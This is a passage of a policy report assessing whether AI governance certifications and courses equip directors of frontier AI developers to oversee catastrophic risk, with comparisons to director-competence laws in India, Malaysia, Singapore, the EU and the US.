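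Designing an evaluation is much harder than answering any multiple-choice question in the AIGP or PECB exams. A student who has tried to design a test for deception will know several ways such a test can miss it and could raise them with management. But the suggested capabilities also include "fairness", so a student can complete the lab without considering a catastrophic risk. Law students write a research paper of at least 25 pages instead of doing the lab, so a future general counsel could take the course without ever designing an evaluation.

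### Coverage of the five subjects

| Subject | BlueDot, *Frontier AI Governance* | BlueDot, *AGI Strategy* | Center for AI Safety | Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The catastrophic harms themselves | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Dangerous-capability tests and thresholds | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Decisions to train, pause, use internally or release | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| The limits of safety evidence | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
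| The board's powers to stop work, commission outside tests and report | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The course in the first column covers frontier AI but scores only 1 for harms, because the only session that names catastrophic capabilities was still unfinished in August. Finishing it would raise the score to 2. The Stanford lab comes close to level 3 on the limits of safety evidence. It falls short because students design a test but never have to decide whether a set of results is good enough to go ahead, and because they may choose to test for fairness.

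These scores are still clearly better than those of the AIGP and PECB's exam, which got level 1 on every subject. The biggest difference is in decisions to slow down. The reading list for that session in BlueDot Impact's *Unit 5* includes an essay on if-then commitments, in which a developer states in advance what it will do if a model has a given dangerous ability. A director who had read it would probably have asked OpenAI's management for such a commitment before the August restart.

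BlueDot also has a session on open weights, which the yardstick covers only as one kind of release. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers set during training, anyone can download the model and alter it. The developer cannot recall the copies, so a board that approves such a release by mistake cannot reverse it.

### What a director would still lack

BlueDot tells applicants that *Frontier AI Governance* is not about corporate compliance or a company's internal rules on AI use. None of the published outlines includes directors' fiduciary duties, which are their legal obligations of care and loyalty to the company. The Stanford lecture and a section of the Center for AI Safety's textbook cover corporate governance, but neither provider lists board committee work as a topic.

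Much of the material is also aimed at governments. A participant might conclude that development should slow down under an international agreement, and could well be right. But a director has to vote while no such agreement exists and competitors are still training models, and has to question a chief executive who knows far more about the company's model and wants an answer by the end of the meeting.

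Reading a system card is good practice for this, but a committee member may have only a weekend to find the weak points in a long safety report. BlueDot mentions no exercise with that kind of deadline. NACD's timed practice cases for its general directorship exam are closer to how a board works, but they don't cover frontier models.

### What the certificates prove

BlueDot gives a digital certificate to participants who complete *AGI Strategy* and mentions no grades, pass mark or expiry date. It describes all its certificates as course completion certificates. The May outline of *Frontier AI Governance* ended with a page headed "Certificate" but included no criteria, and the current course page doesn't mention a certificate.

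Attendance seems to be the main requirement. BlueDot Impact's *Policies*, on its older website, requires participants to attend a discussion every week, although they can switch groups when they are busy. Those who don't comply may get a written warning, and BlueDot removes people only "in very rare cases". It has no published rule for failing someone who attends every week but doesn't understand the material. An earlier version, BlueDot Impact's *AI Governance Course*, ended with a four-week project that produced work outsiders could read. The current outline has no such project.

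Other groups may also teach BlueDot's material. BlueDot Impact's *Running versions of our courses* bars them from issuing certificates for BlueDot's own course but allows them to issue certificates for their own courses "based on" its curriculum. These certificates could look nearly the same as BlueDot's on a CV.

The Center for AI Safety awarded its 2024 certificate to participants who attended the first phase and submitted something from the project. It published no standard for the submission and set no expiry date for the certificate, so this too is a certificate of completion, although a nominating committee could ask to read the project.

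Students can fail the Stanford course, and they do if any work they submit contains "hallucinations", or false material that an AI tool made up. A grade is the best evidence of learning that any of these courses provides, but it never expires and nobody has to update it. Persily and colleagues dated their syllabus 19 September 2025, ten days before SB 53 became law and ten months before the Hugging Face incident.

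BlueDot Impact wrote that around 1,000 of the roughly 5,000 people it had trained by then worked in "high-impact jobs" at organisations including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute. It didn't define such a job, explain how it had counted them or separate out the people who already had one before the course. Even a careful count wouldn't show whether graduates can oversee a company, because directors must be willing to challenge executives and an excellent researcher may be too deferential to do so.

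### Do the courses teach one view of AI risk?

Some providers come from a community that has largely concluded that advanced AI could be catastrophic. One objection is that a law requiring directors to take one of their courses would make them study one side of an unresolved dispute.

BlueDot's own account of its aims gives this objection some support. It advertises *AGI Strategy* to people who "don't think the people building AGI have a serious plan", and offers them a "launchpad" for a career in AI safety. BlueDot Impact's *Am I the right fit for BlueDot's courses* says that its courses are designed for people who recognise the risks of new technologies and want to act on them. One participant, who works on science and innovation in Nigeria, wrote in *Completing the BlueDot AGI Strategy Course* that the course moves towards "what one can do, not just what one can say".

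BlueDot Impact planned its current courses after more than 50 interviews with experts "across the AI safety community", a method unlikely to find people who think the community is wrong. It proposed several layers of defence against dangerous AI, including preventing some training altogether. It accepted that people would disagree fiercely about where to set the thresholds, but argued that the debate "shouldn't be whether we need these defensive layers". Its *AI Governance Fast-Track* course has also appeared on an opportunities board for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.

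The older reading lists lean the same way. In *AI Governance (Q3 2023 Cohort)*, a week on the challenges of AI safety had five readings, including two by BlueDot and "Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment". In February 2026, the list on preventing dangerous training in BlueDot Impact's *Unit 4* included an open letter urging an international treaty, but no reading had a title that indicated an argument against restrictions.

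The newer lists are more balanced. For the session on slowing development, BlueDot assigns both a proposed international agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence and "AI Pause Will Likely Backfire". The session's first reading, *On Restraining AI Development for the Sake of Safety*, is sympathetic to restraint but treats its practical feasibility and desirability as the hard questions. The open-weights list in BlueDot Impact's *Unit 5* includes papers from both sides, and Persily and colleagues also assign two of them at Stanford. *AGI Strategy* now has a session called "Examining the objections".

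The Center for AI Safety lets participants write a critique of AI safety claims they disagree with. Its honourable mentions for 2025 include a project called "What if we just…didn't build AGI?" and another on whether AI systems reason. The Stanford teachers introduce the dispute in the first lecture, for which students read *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, and *AI as Normal Technology*, which predicts that AI will spread more slowly, as earlier technologies did.

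University courses do not always have independent syllabuses, however. Michelle Nie taught an AI governance course at Sciences Po in Paris in 2024 and acknowledged that she took much of her slide material from BlueDot's 2023 curriculum.

The objection is therefore stronger against BlueDot's recruitment and career advice than against its current readings. A director who thinks the danger is exaggerated would read some good arguments for that view, but would then spend the last unit of either course planning how to contribute to the field. A course for directors could easily drop that unit, but it would still have to cover catastrophic risks, because SB 53 requires large frontier developers to assess them even if every director thinks they are unlikely.

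## How exam content is chosen, and why catastrophic risk is left out

The teachers at Stanford could put SB 53 on their reading list simply because they thought students should read it. A certifier that follows ISO/IEC 17024 has less freedom, because it must study what people in a job do and base its exam on that. An exam properly built this way leaves out nearly everything that happens at only a handful of companies.

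ISO (2026) published a new edition of the standard in March. It adds requirements on the use of AI in certification, according to European Accreditation's *Publication of the new international standards*, but these concern how certifiers work, not what they examine. Certifiers are still adapting. In August, IAS, one of PECB's accreditors, told certifiers to compare their systems with the new requirements and update their documents (*ISO IEC 17024 Transition Policy*, 2026). PECB's handbook and the guidance described below refer to the 2012 edition.

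### Asking people what they do

The certifier first has to choose which job the exam is for, which determines whose work it studies. ISO's *Certification of persons* (2016) defines a category of certification as a specific profession, occupation or job-related skill set, and gives crane operation as an example. "Director of a frontier AI developer" and "AI governance professional" could both be categories.

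The next step is the practice analysis. According to *Certification Schemes* (2021), from the International Accreditation Forum (IAF), an association of accreditors, this analysis must identify the tasks, the competence each task requires, any prerequisites, the content and form of the exam, and how often holders must recertify.

According to the IAPP's general candidate handbook (2025), its exam development boards turn "large-scale surveys of qualified professionals" into a list of topics. The AIGP board includes people from Kainos, an IT company, and Omnicom, an advertising group (IAPP, *AIGP Exam Development Board*). Like most employers of AI governance staff, such companies use AI or build products with it.

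The IAPP doesn't explain in the handbook how it uses survey answers to set the number of questions on each topic. An invented example shows what tends to happen. Suppose a certifier surveys 1,000 people in AI governance, ten of whom work at frontier developers. They rate 40 tasks from 0 ("I never do this") to 5 ("central to my job"). Everyone gives 39 ordinary tasks, such as reviewing a supplier's contract, a 3. The remaining task is advising on whether to halt a training run. The ten at frontier developers give it a 5 and the other 990 people give it a 0, so it averages 0.05.

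If the certifier divides 85 questions in proportion to these averages, a question on the decision to halt training would appear in about one of every 28 versions of the exam.

Certifiers could give severe AI risks more weight than they would get from averages alone. Pilots, for example, study engine failure even though few of them will ever experience it, because a mistake could kill everyone on board. But any pilot might face engine failure, whereas a supermarket's privacy officer will never have to advise on a frontier training run.

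### The blueprint of a risk exam

The practice analysis leads to a blueprint. ISACA, an association of IT auditors and risk specialists, publishes one for its Advanced in AI Risk (AAIR) exam, with a list of 23 tasks. Of the exam's 90 questions, about 33 (37%) cover governance, 19 (21%) the AI life cycle and 38 (42%) running a risk programme.

Most of the tasks would be familiar to a risk manager at any large company. Candidates learn to add AI to the risk register, advise on contracts, evaluate controls and include AI in incident plans. They also learn to assess human oversight "at critical decision points" and to include AI risk in reports to management and the board. Certificate holders are therefore more likely to write those reports than to be the directors who have to question them.

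The AAIR gets level 1 on all five subjects of the yardstick. A question about a frontier model could fit under any of its headings on societal implications, model testing, decommissioning, the validation of controls, and oversight, but none of them mentions a catastrophic harm or a reason to stop training.

### Questions with one right answer

Question writers then have to stay within the syllabus. The IAPP promises candidates that every question will fall under a listed topic, so a writer can ask about capability thresholds only if a listed topic covers them.

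The exam format narrows the choice of content further. Fabrey, Dwyer and colleagues (2018) note in *Standard Setting Overview for Credentialing Programs* that the usual method of setting a pass mark implies a single correct answer to each question. Questions like this are easy to write about facts, such as the amount of computing that brings a model under SB 53.

Agreeing on a correct answer is much harder when the question is about a decision. Suppose two rounds of testing have found no dangerous ability in a model, and the question is whether the board should approve its release. Experts may answer differently if they disagree about how dangerous AI is, or if they agree about that but differ in how much they trust the tests. A careful review panel would probably reject the question, and after enough such rejections the exam would contain mostly definitions.

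Exam writers can avoid some of this problem by asking what the board should request before it votes. Two experts who would vote differently on the release might both want to know how hard the testers had tried. NACD's practice cases for its general directorship exam already work this way. Fabrey and colleagues explain that certifiers can adapt the usual method of setting a pass mark to questions with partial credit.

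New questions usually go through a trial before they count toward a candidate's score. ARMA International, which certifies information governance professionals, scores a question only after evaluating it in a trial period. Statisticians look at how many candidates got it right and whether strong candidates did better on it than weak ones. If the weak candidates did better, the question is probably confusing or the answer key is wrong.

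### How experts set a pass mark

The most common way to set a pass mark is a version of the method William Angoff described in 1971. A panel of experts first agrees on what a "minimally qualified candidate", someone who only just deserves the credential, would know. Each expert then estimates the share of such candidates who would answer each question correctly. *Standard Setting*, by NBCRNA, the American body that certifies nurse anaesthetists, gives the example of an estimate of 0.6, which means that 60% of these candidates would get the question right.

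Here are invented estimates from three experts for a five-question exam:

| Question | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Expected score | 3.15 | 3.20 | 3.10 | 3.15 |

The panel expects a minimally qualified candidate to score 3.15 out of 5, or 63%. On an exam with 85 questions of the same average difficulty, the pass mark would be 54. In practice, the experts usually discuss the questions they disagree on and then revise their estimates, sometimes after seeing how real candidates did.

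The pass mark depends heavily on the candidate the experts imagine. If they imagined someone slightly better and raised every estimate by 0.05, it would rise to 58. Fabrey and colleagues report that testing specialists sometimes call the process "arbitrary but not capricious", because nobody can prove the judgments correct but the experts have reasons for them. The certifier's governing board makes the final decision and may adjust the panel's figure.

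The IAPP doesn't name its method in its handbook. PECB gives no derivation for its 70% pass mark in its lead auditor handbook.

A panel for frontier directors would struggle with the first step, picturing a director who is barely competent. Experienced privacy officers can picture a barely competent privacy officer because they have worked with many others, good and bad. Few people have watched more than one frontier developer's board at work, so the panel would have very few examples to compare.

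### Exams that change once a year

The IAPP updates its exams annually and changes about 10% to 15% of the content, which for the AIGP would be roughly 9 to 13 of the 85 scored questions. It announces changes at least 90 days ahead. When the syllabus launched in 2023, the IAPP expected to review it every six months.

Candidates need the IAPP's notice period, because it would be unfair to test them on a topic added the week before. But OpenAI went from the Hugging Face break-in in July 2026 to designating its first model at the Critical level in less time than that. If the next syllabus takes effect in February, as the last two did, candidates could first face a question about the break-in nearly seven months after it happened.

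Certifiers repeat the practice analysis even less often. Fabrey and colleagues cite American accreditation guidance that recommends a new analysis about every five years, or every one to three years in a fast-changing field. Even one year is a long interval in AI governance. A year before the Hugging Face incident, SB 53 was not yet law.

A slow exam could still cover ideas that last, such as the limits of safety evidence, even if OpenAI changes its definition of Critical.

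AIGP holders can renew their certification through activities unrelated to frontier models, even though renewal ought to keep them up to date between exams. The IAPP's general handbook covers conduct somewhat more than the AIGP's own handbook does. Candidates sign a code agreeing to take on only work they can reasonably expect to do competently, and the general handbook mentions that holders can appeal revocation for conduct.

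### An exam for a hundred directors

Someone could instead write an exam specifically for directors of frontier AI companies. A practice analysis of their job would certainly include decisions to halt training. The difficulty would be that the exam would have few candidates.

A generous assumption is that there are ten frontier developers with ten directors each. If all 100 directors sit the exam in the first year and serve for about eight years on average, roughly 12 new directors would sit it in each later year.

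If 60% of such directors can answer a question, the share who get it right in any one sitting will still vary by chance. The standard error of that share is √(0.6 × 0.4 / n), where n is the number of candidates, and the share will fall within about two standard errors of 60% in 19 sittings out of 20.

| Candidates | Standard error | Likely range of correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.5 percentage points | 57% to 63% |
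| 100 | 4.9 points | 50% to 70% |
| 12 | 14 points | 32% to 88% |

With 12 candidates, the statistics could hardly distinguish an easy question from a hard one, and even the first hundred candidates would give only a rough idea of each question's difficulty. Measurement Research Associates' *Comparison of Item Performance with Large and Small Samples* (2010) reports that a group is usually considered "small" if it has fewer than 50 candidates. It also reports that an exam taken by a small group can still separate strong candidates from weak ones reasonably well, even when the statistics for individual questions are less accurate.

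Keeping the standard the same from year to year is another problem. Large certifiers use equating, in which two versions of an exam share some questions. Candidates' results on the shared questions show whether the new version is harder, and the certifier adjusts the pass mark to match. Dwyer (2016), in *Maintaining Equivalent Cut Scores for Small Sample Test Forms*, tested equating on small samples drawn from a national exam with 4,397 candidates. It produced less biased and less erratic pass marks than asking a panel to set the pass mark again from scratch. Fabrey and colleagues cite the study as showing that equating works with as few as 25 candidates. It would take about two years for that many new directors to sit a frontier exam.

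A small certifier can also reuse the same questions and treat each version of the exam as equally difficult. That would be risky when new directors sit on boards with people who took the exam last year and could share the questions.

The panel that sets the pass mark would also reduce the number of candidates available to sit the exam. Dwyer's exam had 13 panellists. Panellists see the questions, so they can't then sit the exam as ordinary candidates, and new certifiers often award them the credential instead. If all 13 were serving directors, about one in eight of the first holders would have received the credential for serving on the panel. Former directors, regulators and outside safety researchers could fill some of the places instead.

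Small professions can also examine people on cases. However, *Standard setting using programmatic thinking for small cohort performance-based exams* reports that small specialist medical colleges in Australia cannot use the existing ways of setting a pass mark for performance exams. Examiners can instead write the standard into the marking scale. They describe a poor, borderline and good response to each part of a case, and compare the candidate with those descriptions as they mark.

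Examining each candidate's judgment in person would suit frontier directors well. There are too few of them for reliable multiple-choice statistics, but few enough to make in-person exams affordable. If two examiners spent two hours with each of 100 directors, the exams would take 400 examiner hours, or ten weeks of full-time work for one person. A mass-market certifier with thousands of candidates could not easily do that for the price of an AIGP exam.

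### What a pass shows

IAF (2021) defines validity as evidence that an assessment measures what it is intended to measure, "as defined by the certification scheme". So a valid exam, like an accredited one, need not cover catastrophic risk. Certifiers that follow the standard must regularly confirm that their exams are fair, valid and reliable, for example with statistics on results.

In the candidate guides and exam outlines discussed here, the IAPP, PECB and ISACA cite no study of whether people who pass go on to do the job better. The IAPP also doesn't give a pass rate in its handbook.

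A pass rate would be less informative than it sounds, because certifiers often look at the likely pass rate before they set the pass mark. Fabrey and colleagues think certifiers would almost certainly change a pass mark that produced a pass rate of 0% or 100%. A rate of 70% may therefore partly reflect what the certifier thought reasonable.

Studying later performance requires an independent measure of competence, which Fabrey and colleagues say certifiers typically lack. Directors of frontier AI companies would be especially hard to study because there are few of them, they make decisions jointly, and a board that takes a terrible risk may see no bad results for years. Researchers could more easily give certificate holders and other directors the same case file about restarting a training run, then have examiners mark the responses without knowing who held a certificate.

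There is better evidence on how language models do. Witherspoon, Aye and Hao (2025), in *Can We Trust AI to Govern AI?*, gave ten models the IAPP's practice exam for the AIGP. The models had no reference materials or tools. They scored from 72.7%, for a small Llama model from Meta, to 93.9%, for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The average was 89%, higher than on any of the three IAPP privacy exams in the study. (The prompt listed Europe's GDPR among American privacy laws, which does not seem to have held the models back.)

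Witherspoon and colleagues count nine of the ten models as certain to pass, using an unofficial threshold of 83.3%. Elsewhere they cite 85%, from a training website. At that threshold, Claude 3.5 Haiku would have fallen just short, with 84 of 99 questions right. They used a practice exam, not the live one, and all ten models date from 2025 or earlier.

Models have done well on other professional exams. In *CyberCertBench* (2026), leading models met or exceeded a typical 80% pass mark on Cisco's IT questions, but did less well on questions about formal industrial standards. *Can Language Models Pass Software Testing Certification Exams?* (2026) warns that publicly available exam questions may have been in the models' training data, so some high scores may come partly from memorization.

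If a model can pass an exam, a director without the certificate could look up many of the same answers on a phone during a board meeting. The exam may still be hard for people, who have to learn what the model absorbed in training. Witherspoon and colleagues acknowledge that the exams don't cover all the work and judgment the profession requires. If a director needed that judgment to assess the developer's own model, relying on the same model for it would be an obvious problem.

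### The credentials compared

The table lists the 15 credentials that have coverage levels. It leaves out BSI's and DNV's auditor courses and NACD's general directorship exam, which have no scores.

| Credential | Assessment | Harms | Tests and thresholds | Decisions | Limits of evidence | Board's powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIGP | Multiple-choice exam | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| PECB lead auditor | Open-book multiple-choice exam; experience for the higher titles | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
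| AAIR | 90-question exam | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| NACD and Carnegie Mellon | Final exam, format not stated | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| NACD, whole board | None stated | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Governance Institute of Australia | Multiple-choice quiz; unmarked case | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Diligent | Final exam | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| INSEAD | None stated | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Singapore Management University | None stated | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
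| UNSW | Unexplained "assessment instruments" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cambridge Judge Business School | Simulations, no marking stated | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| BlueDot, *Frontier AI Governance* | None stated | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| BlueDot, *AGI Strategy* | None stated | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Center for AI Safety | Project, no published standard | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Stanford | Graded papers and technical lab | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

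All six credentials with an exam or quiz get level 1 on every subject. Of the five credentials that reach level 2 on any subject, four have no published marking standard. The fifth, Stanford, has graded work and the highest scores. Its teachers chose the topics themselves and read long written answers, so they didn't need a survey of jobholders or questions with a single right answer.

The exam format can't fully explain why catastrophic risk is left out, because INSEAD mentions no exam and gets the same scores as the AIGP. Courses for directors also follow demand, which comes mostly from companies that use AI.

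No credential scores above 1 on the board's powers to stop work, commission outside tests and report. Directors' associations teach what a board is allowed to do, usually at companies that buy AI. The AI safety courses cover what frontier models might do, but most of their students will never sit on a board.

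## Laws that already require directors to take a course or pass a test

A legislature that wanted the directors of frontier AI companies to prove their competence could borrow a rule from another field. India makes many independent directors pass a test. Malaysia and Singapore require directors to take courses, and the European Union requires managers to train in cybersecurity but does not specify a course. American securities rules define a financial expert by what the person understands, and bank supervisors in Europe assess directors individually. Writing each of these rules meant deciding what would count as proof, who would check it and what would happen to a director who failed.

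### India's test for independent directors

Since 1 December 2019, India has required anyone who wants to become an independent director to join a data bank at the Indian Institute of Corporate Affairs before appointment and then, unless exempt, pass the institute's online test. An independent director sits on a company's board without working for the company or having close ties to the people who control it. The requirement is in Rule 6 of the Companies (Appointment and Qualification of Directors) Rules, which the Institute of Chartered Accountants of India publishes with amendments.

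Under a companion set of rules, the test covers company law, securities law, basic accountancy and other subjects relevant to an independent director's work. The pass mark is 50%. As in the AIGP, it applies only to the total score. Candidates have two years from the day they enter the data bank to pass, and can take the test as often as they like.

The institute runs the test and removes the names of people who miss the deadline. Directors must also declare to their board that they have registered and kept their registration current. The declaration doesn't cover the test, so a board has to ask to find out whether a new director has passed.

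The penalty for failing is mild. A director removed from the data bank can pay 1,000 rupees to return for a year in a separate "restored" category. If they still haven't passed by the end of that year, the institute removes them again and they have to reapply. A new application appears to start another two-year period, so someone who never passes could spend most of five years in the data bank. Rule 6 requires independent directors to stay registered while they hold office, but it has no provision for removing those who don't from the board.

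The government has loosened the rule several times:

| Provision | December 2019 | Now | Date of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass mark | 60% | 50% | December 2020 |
| Time allowed to pass | 1 year | 2 years | December 2020 |
| Experience as a director or senior manager that exempts someone | 10 years | 3 years | December 2020 |
| Lawyers, accountants and company secretaries with 10 years in practice | No exemption | Exempt | August 2021 |
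| Return after removal | No special route | One year in the restored category | June 2022 |

Directors who already had seats in 2019 also got more time to register. The government first gave them three months, then extended this four times in 2020, to a total of 13 months. Candidates have always had unlimited attempts at the test.

The exemption for experience also became broader. It originally covered service at Indian listed companies and larger unlisted ones. It now also covers service at foreign companies with at least $2 million in share capital, at state corporations, and as a senior civil servant handling matters such as finance or industry. Three years in any of these roles is enough.

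These exemptions are defensible for a test of company law, because someone who has helped to run a listed company for three years has probably met most of the subjects in practice. But the test now applies mainly to newcomers, and the exemption for accountants may matter most. *India's ICAI plans certification course for independent directors* (Jha, 2026) reports a senior ICAI official's claim that chartered accountants serve as audit committee chairs and independent directors at around 75% of India's listed companies. The institute has an interest in a high figure, and not all of these accountants will have the ten years in practice that the exemption requires, but a group that holds many board seats can often skip the test.

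The same institute is preparing its own certification course for independent directors. According to Jha, the course will cover their statutory duties, including the duty to question management, and will probably start by the end of October 2026. Jha describes it as an additional route to certification and does not say it will replace the government's test.

India's most recent amendment to these Rules took effect on 31 March 2026. It mostly concerns how directors file their identity details, according to Mondaq's *MCA Issues Companies (Appointment And Qualification Of Directors) Amendment Rules, 2025*.

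The Corporate Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2026, which is before parliament, would make a larger change. It would bar anyone from becoming a director unless the board had assessed them as "fit and proper", using criteria that the government could set later. On 3 August, a joint parliamentary committee recommended deleting this provision because it thought the provision gave the government too broad a power in a matter with significant civil consequences, according to PRS Legislative Research's *Joint Parliamentary Committee Report Summary* (2026). The test was still a proposal in mid-September, when Business Standard's *Wanted, a fit and proper director* (2026) described the Bill. A law that required directors to be "competent in AI" and let a ministry define the term would invite the same objection.

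### Compulsory courses in Malaysia and Singapore

Malaysia's Mandatory Accreditation Programme is a course for directors of companies listed on Bursa Malaysia, the national stock exchange. Despite its name, it does not involve accreditation in the sense used here. Part I covers corporate governance, including directors' roles, duties and liabilities and their obligations under the exchange's listing rules. On 6 June 2023, the exchange and the country's securities regulator added a compulsory Part II on sustainability (Securities Commission Malaysia, *SC, Bursa Roll Out Mandatory Sustainability Onboarding Programme for Directors of PLCs*, 2023). Fintech News Malaysia (2023) described Part II's content as baseline knowledge.

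Under the listing rules, a new director has four months from appointment to complete Part I and 18 months to complete Part II. Directors who were already in office when Part II began had until 1 August 2025 to complete it. There appears to be no minimum score. A director who doesn't complete the course breaches the listing rules, and the exchange can discipline them.

Singapore requires training for anyone who joins the board of a listed company without having been a director of one before. Under the practice note that the Singapore Exchange (SGX) issues for Catalist, its market for smaller and fast-growing companies, these directors must "attend" a listed training programme within a year of appointment. The note sets no pass mark, so attendance is enough.

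A director must attend every core module, plus the electives relevant to their position on the board. SGX's *Enhancements to Sustainability Reporting Regime and Board Diversity Disclosures* set out a version of the main course in 2022. Its core modules included board dynamics, stakeholder engagement and environmental and social issues, and its electives covered the audit, risk, nominating and remuneration committees. A director who joined the risk committee therefore had to take the elective on risk committees, a sensible link between role and training that the Indian test lacks.

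The company's nominating committee first decides whether to excuse a new director, which it can do "in exceptional circumstances" if it judges that their experience is comparable to having served on a listed board. The company must publish the committee's reasons when it announces the appointment, so shareholders can see them and object. The exchange can also overrule the committee and order the director to attend. In India, by contrast, a director with three years' experience is exempt automatically.

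SGX (2018) set out the same arrangement in a practice note for the exchange's main market, effective from January 2019. The note also required new directors of firms that manage real estate investment trusts to take an extra course. The exchange amended the training rules for both markets on 6 February 2026, and SGX's *Rule Amendments* lists no later change to them.

The Singapore Institute of Directors runs the main course, which first-time directors can take to meet the listing rule without sitting an exam. It also runs a longer programme for aspiring directors, who can call themselves accredited directors if they pass an exam. But passing that exam does not satisfy the listing rule. According to the institute's *Board Readiness Programme 2.0* (2026), graduates meet the rule by completing a further bridging programme.

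Singapore made sustainability training mandatory for every director of a listed company in 2022, a year before Malaysia. Directors had to attend one of eight courses meant to give them basic knowledge, according to Drew Network Asia's *SGX announces mandatory sustainability training for listed company directors*. Mondo Visione's *SGX RegCo announces start of sustainability training for company directors* reported that the courses differed in length and some were online. First-time directors could meet the requirement through the course they already had to take.

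This is the closest precedent for adding AI to what directors must study. In both countries an exchange required whole boards, including people with decades of experience, to study a subject that most directors had never studied. The exchanges could do this because they required only a short course. An exam that half of a company's directors might fail would have been much harder to impose.

Some of Singapore's new training is voluntary. In August 2026 the government launched a programme with a free module on directors' responsibilities and a paid part that goes further (Rajah, 2026, *Singapore Institute of Directors (SID) Directors Conference 2026 Opening Keynote Address*). It is open to all current and aspiring directors, including foreign ones.

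### NIS2 and training without a named course

The NIS2 Directive is the European Union's 2022 law on cybersecurity in sectors such as energy, transport, banking and health. Under Article 20, the "management bodies" of the organisations it covers must approve their cybersecurity measures and oversee how staff carry them out. Members of those bodies must also "follow training".

The directive doesn't specify a course, provider, length or exam. *Board Training* quotes the purpose in full, which is for members to gain enough knowledge and skill to identify risks and to assess both the organisation's cybersecurity practices and their effect on its services. This purpose fits an outside director's job well.

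The law firm DLA Piper (2025) summarises this as a duty on management bodies to make sure they have sufficient knowledge and skills. The law's wording is a little weaker. It requires members to follow training that is meant to give them knowledge, so a director who attended a course and understood none of it could argue that they had complied.

The European Commission's first draft, *NIS 2 Directive, Proposal 16.12.2020*, required members of the management body to follow "specific trainings, on a regular basis". The final article drops the word "specific" and places "on a regular basis" after a clause that only encourages organisations to train their employees, so it is unclear from the directive alone whether directors must repeat their own training. Member states can settle this in the national laws that put the directive into effect, which they were all supposed to have by October 2024.

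Enforcement is also a matter for each country. Article 20 of *The NIS 2 Directive, Final Text* requires member states to ensure that management bodies can be held liable for breaches of Article 21, which requires the security measures themselves. Article 20 sets no penalty of its own for missed training. The training duty is likely to matter most after something has gone wrong, when a regulator or claimant asks what the directors knew. A certificate from any provider would then be helpful evidence, although directors are not required to obtain one.

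### The audit committee's financial expert

After the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, the United States introduced a disclosure rule instead. Section 407 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to make public companies disclose whether their audit committee, the part of the board that oversees the accounts, has at least one financial expert. A company without one must explain why but does not have to appoint one, although the main American stock exchanges separately require some financial expertise on the committee.

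The SEC adopted its definition in January 2003. The board decides whether a director meets it, and the company then names that director in its filings. An expert must have five attributes:

- an understanding of accounting principles and financial statements;
- the ability to assess how those principles apply to estimates, accruals and reserves;
- experience of preparing, auditing, analysing or evaluating accounts about as complex as the company's own, or of actively supervising people who do;
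- an understanding of internal controls over financial reporting;
- an understanding of what an audit committee does.

The third attribute was the most disputed. In its October 2002 proposal, the SEC would have accepted only direct experience of preparing or auditing accounts, which in practice meant accountants, auditors and finance chiefs. Many commenters objected that this would exclude capable people and leave companies with too few candidates. The SEC then added experience of analysis, evaluation and active supervision, which let in investment analysts, venture capitalists and chief executives who had supervised a finance department. It also accepted "other relevant experience", as long as the company describes it.

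A professional licence plays only a small part in the SEC's definition of an expert. The SEC's proposal listed factors for boards to weigh, including whether the person was a certified public accountant in good standing and whether a recognised private body had certified their expertise, but the final definition has no such list. The SEC also warned that experience as an accountant or auditor does not by itself justify calling someone an expert. For example, a licensed accountant who has audited only small shops might lack experience with accounts as complex as a multinational bank's.

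The SEC was worried that nobody would want the title if it brought extra liability, so under its rule, naming a director as the expert does not increase that person's duties or reduce anyone else's.

This design relies heavily on the board, which has an obvious incentive to find that one of its members qualifies. But the company must name the expert publicly, so investors can check the person's career. No exam board has to decide what the director should know, and the requirement adjusts to the company, because a more complex business needs an expert who has dealt with that complexity.

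### The cybersecurity expert that never arrived

Two decades later, in March 2022, the SEC proposed a similar rule for cybersecurity. Companies would have had to disclose whether any directors had expertise in the subject, name any who did, and describe their expertise. In judging expertise, a board could have considered previous work in cybersecurity, a certification or degree, and other knowledge or skills. A certification would have been neither required nor automatically enough.

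Even a duty to disclose can push companies to change their boards, since few would want to report that they have no expert. Critics argued that the rule would pressure companies to recruit from a small pool of specialists, perhaps at the expense of directors with broader experience.

The SEC dropped the requirement from its final rule in July 2023. It said it was persuaded that managers mostly design and run cybersecurity, and that directors with general skills in risk and strategy can often oversee them without being specialists. The final rule requires companies to describe how the board oversees cybersecurity risk and what expertise the responsible managers have. It still lists certifications as one example of that expertise.

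The first half of that reasoning applies to catastrophic AI risk, because the engineers will always know more about a model than the board. The second half is less certain to apply. Directors overseeing cybersecurity can draw on outside auditors, insurers and long experience of attacks on other companies. OpenAI's directors had little outside evidence about the August 2026 restart, so general skill in questioning managers was less useful.

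### Approval of individual bank directors

Bank supervisors assess the person instead of relying on an exam or self-description. Since 2016, a UK bank's chair, the chairs of its main board committees and its senior independent director have needed regulators' approval before they start. The bank assesses its other outside directors itself and notifies the regulator. The assessment covers honesty and reputation, competence, and financial soundness.

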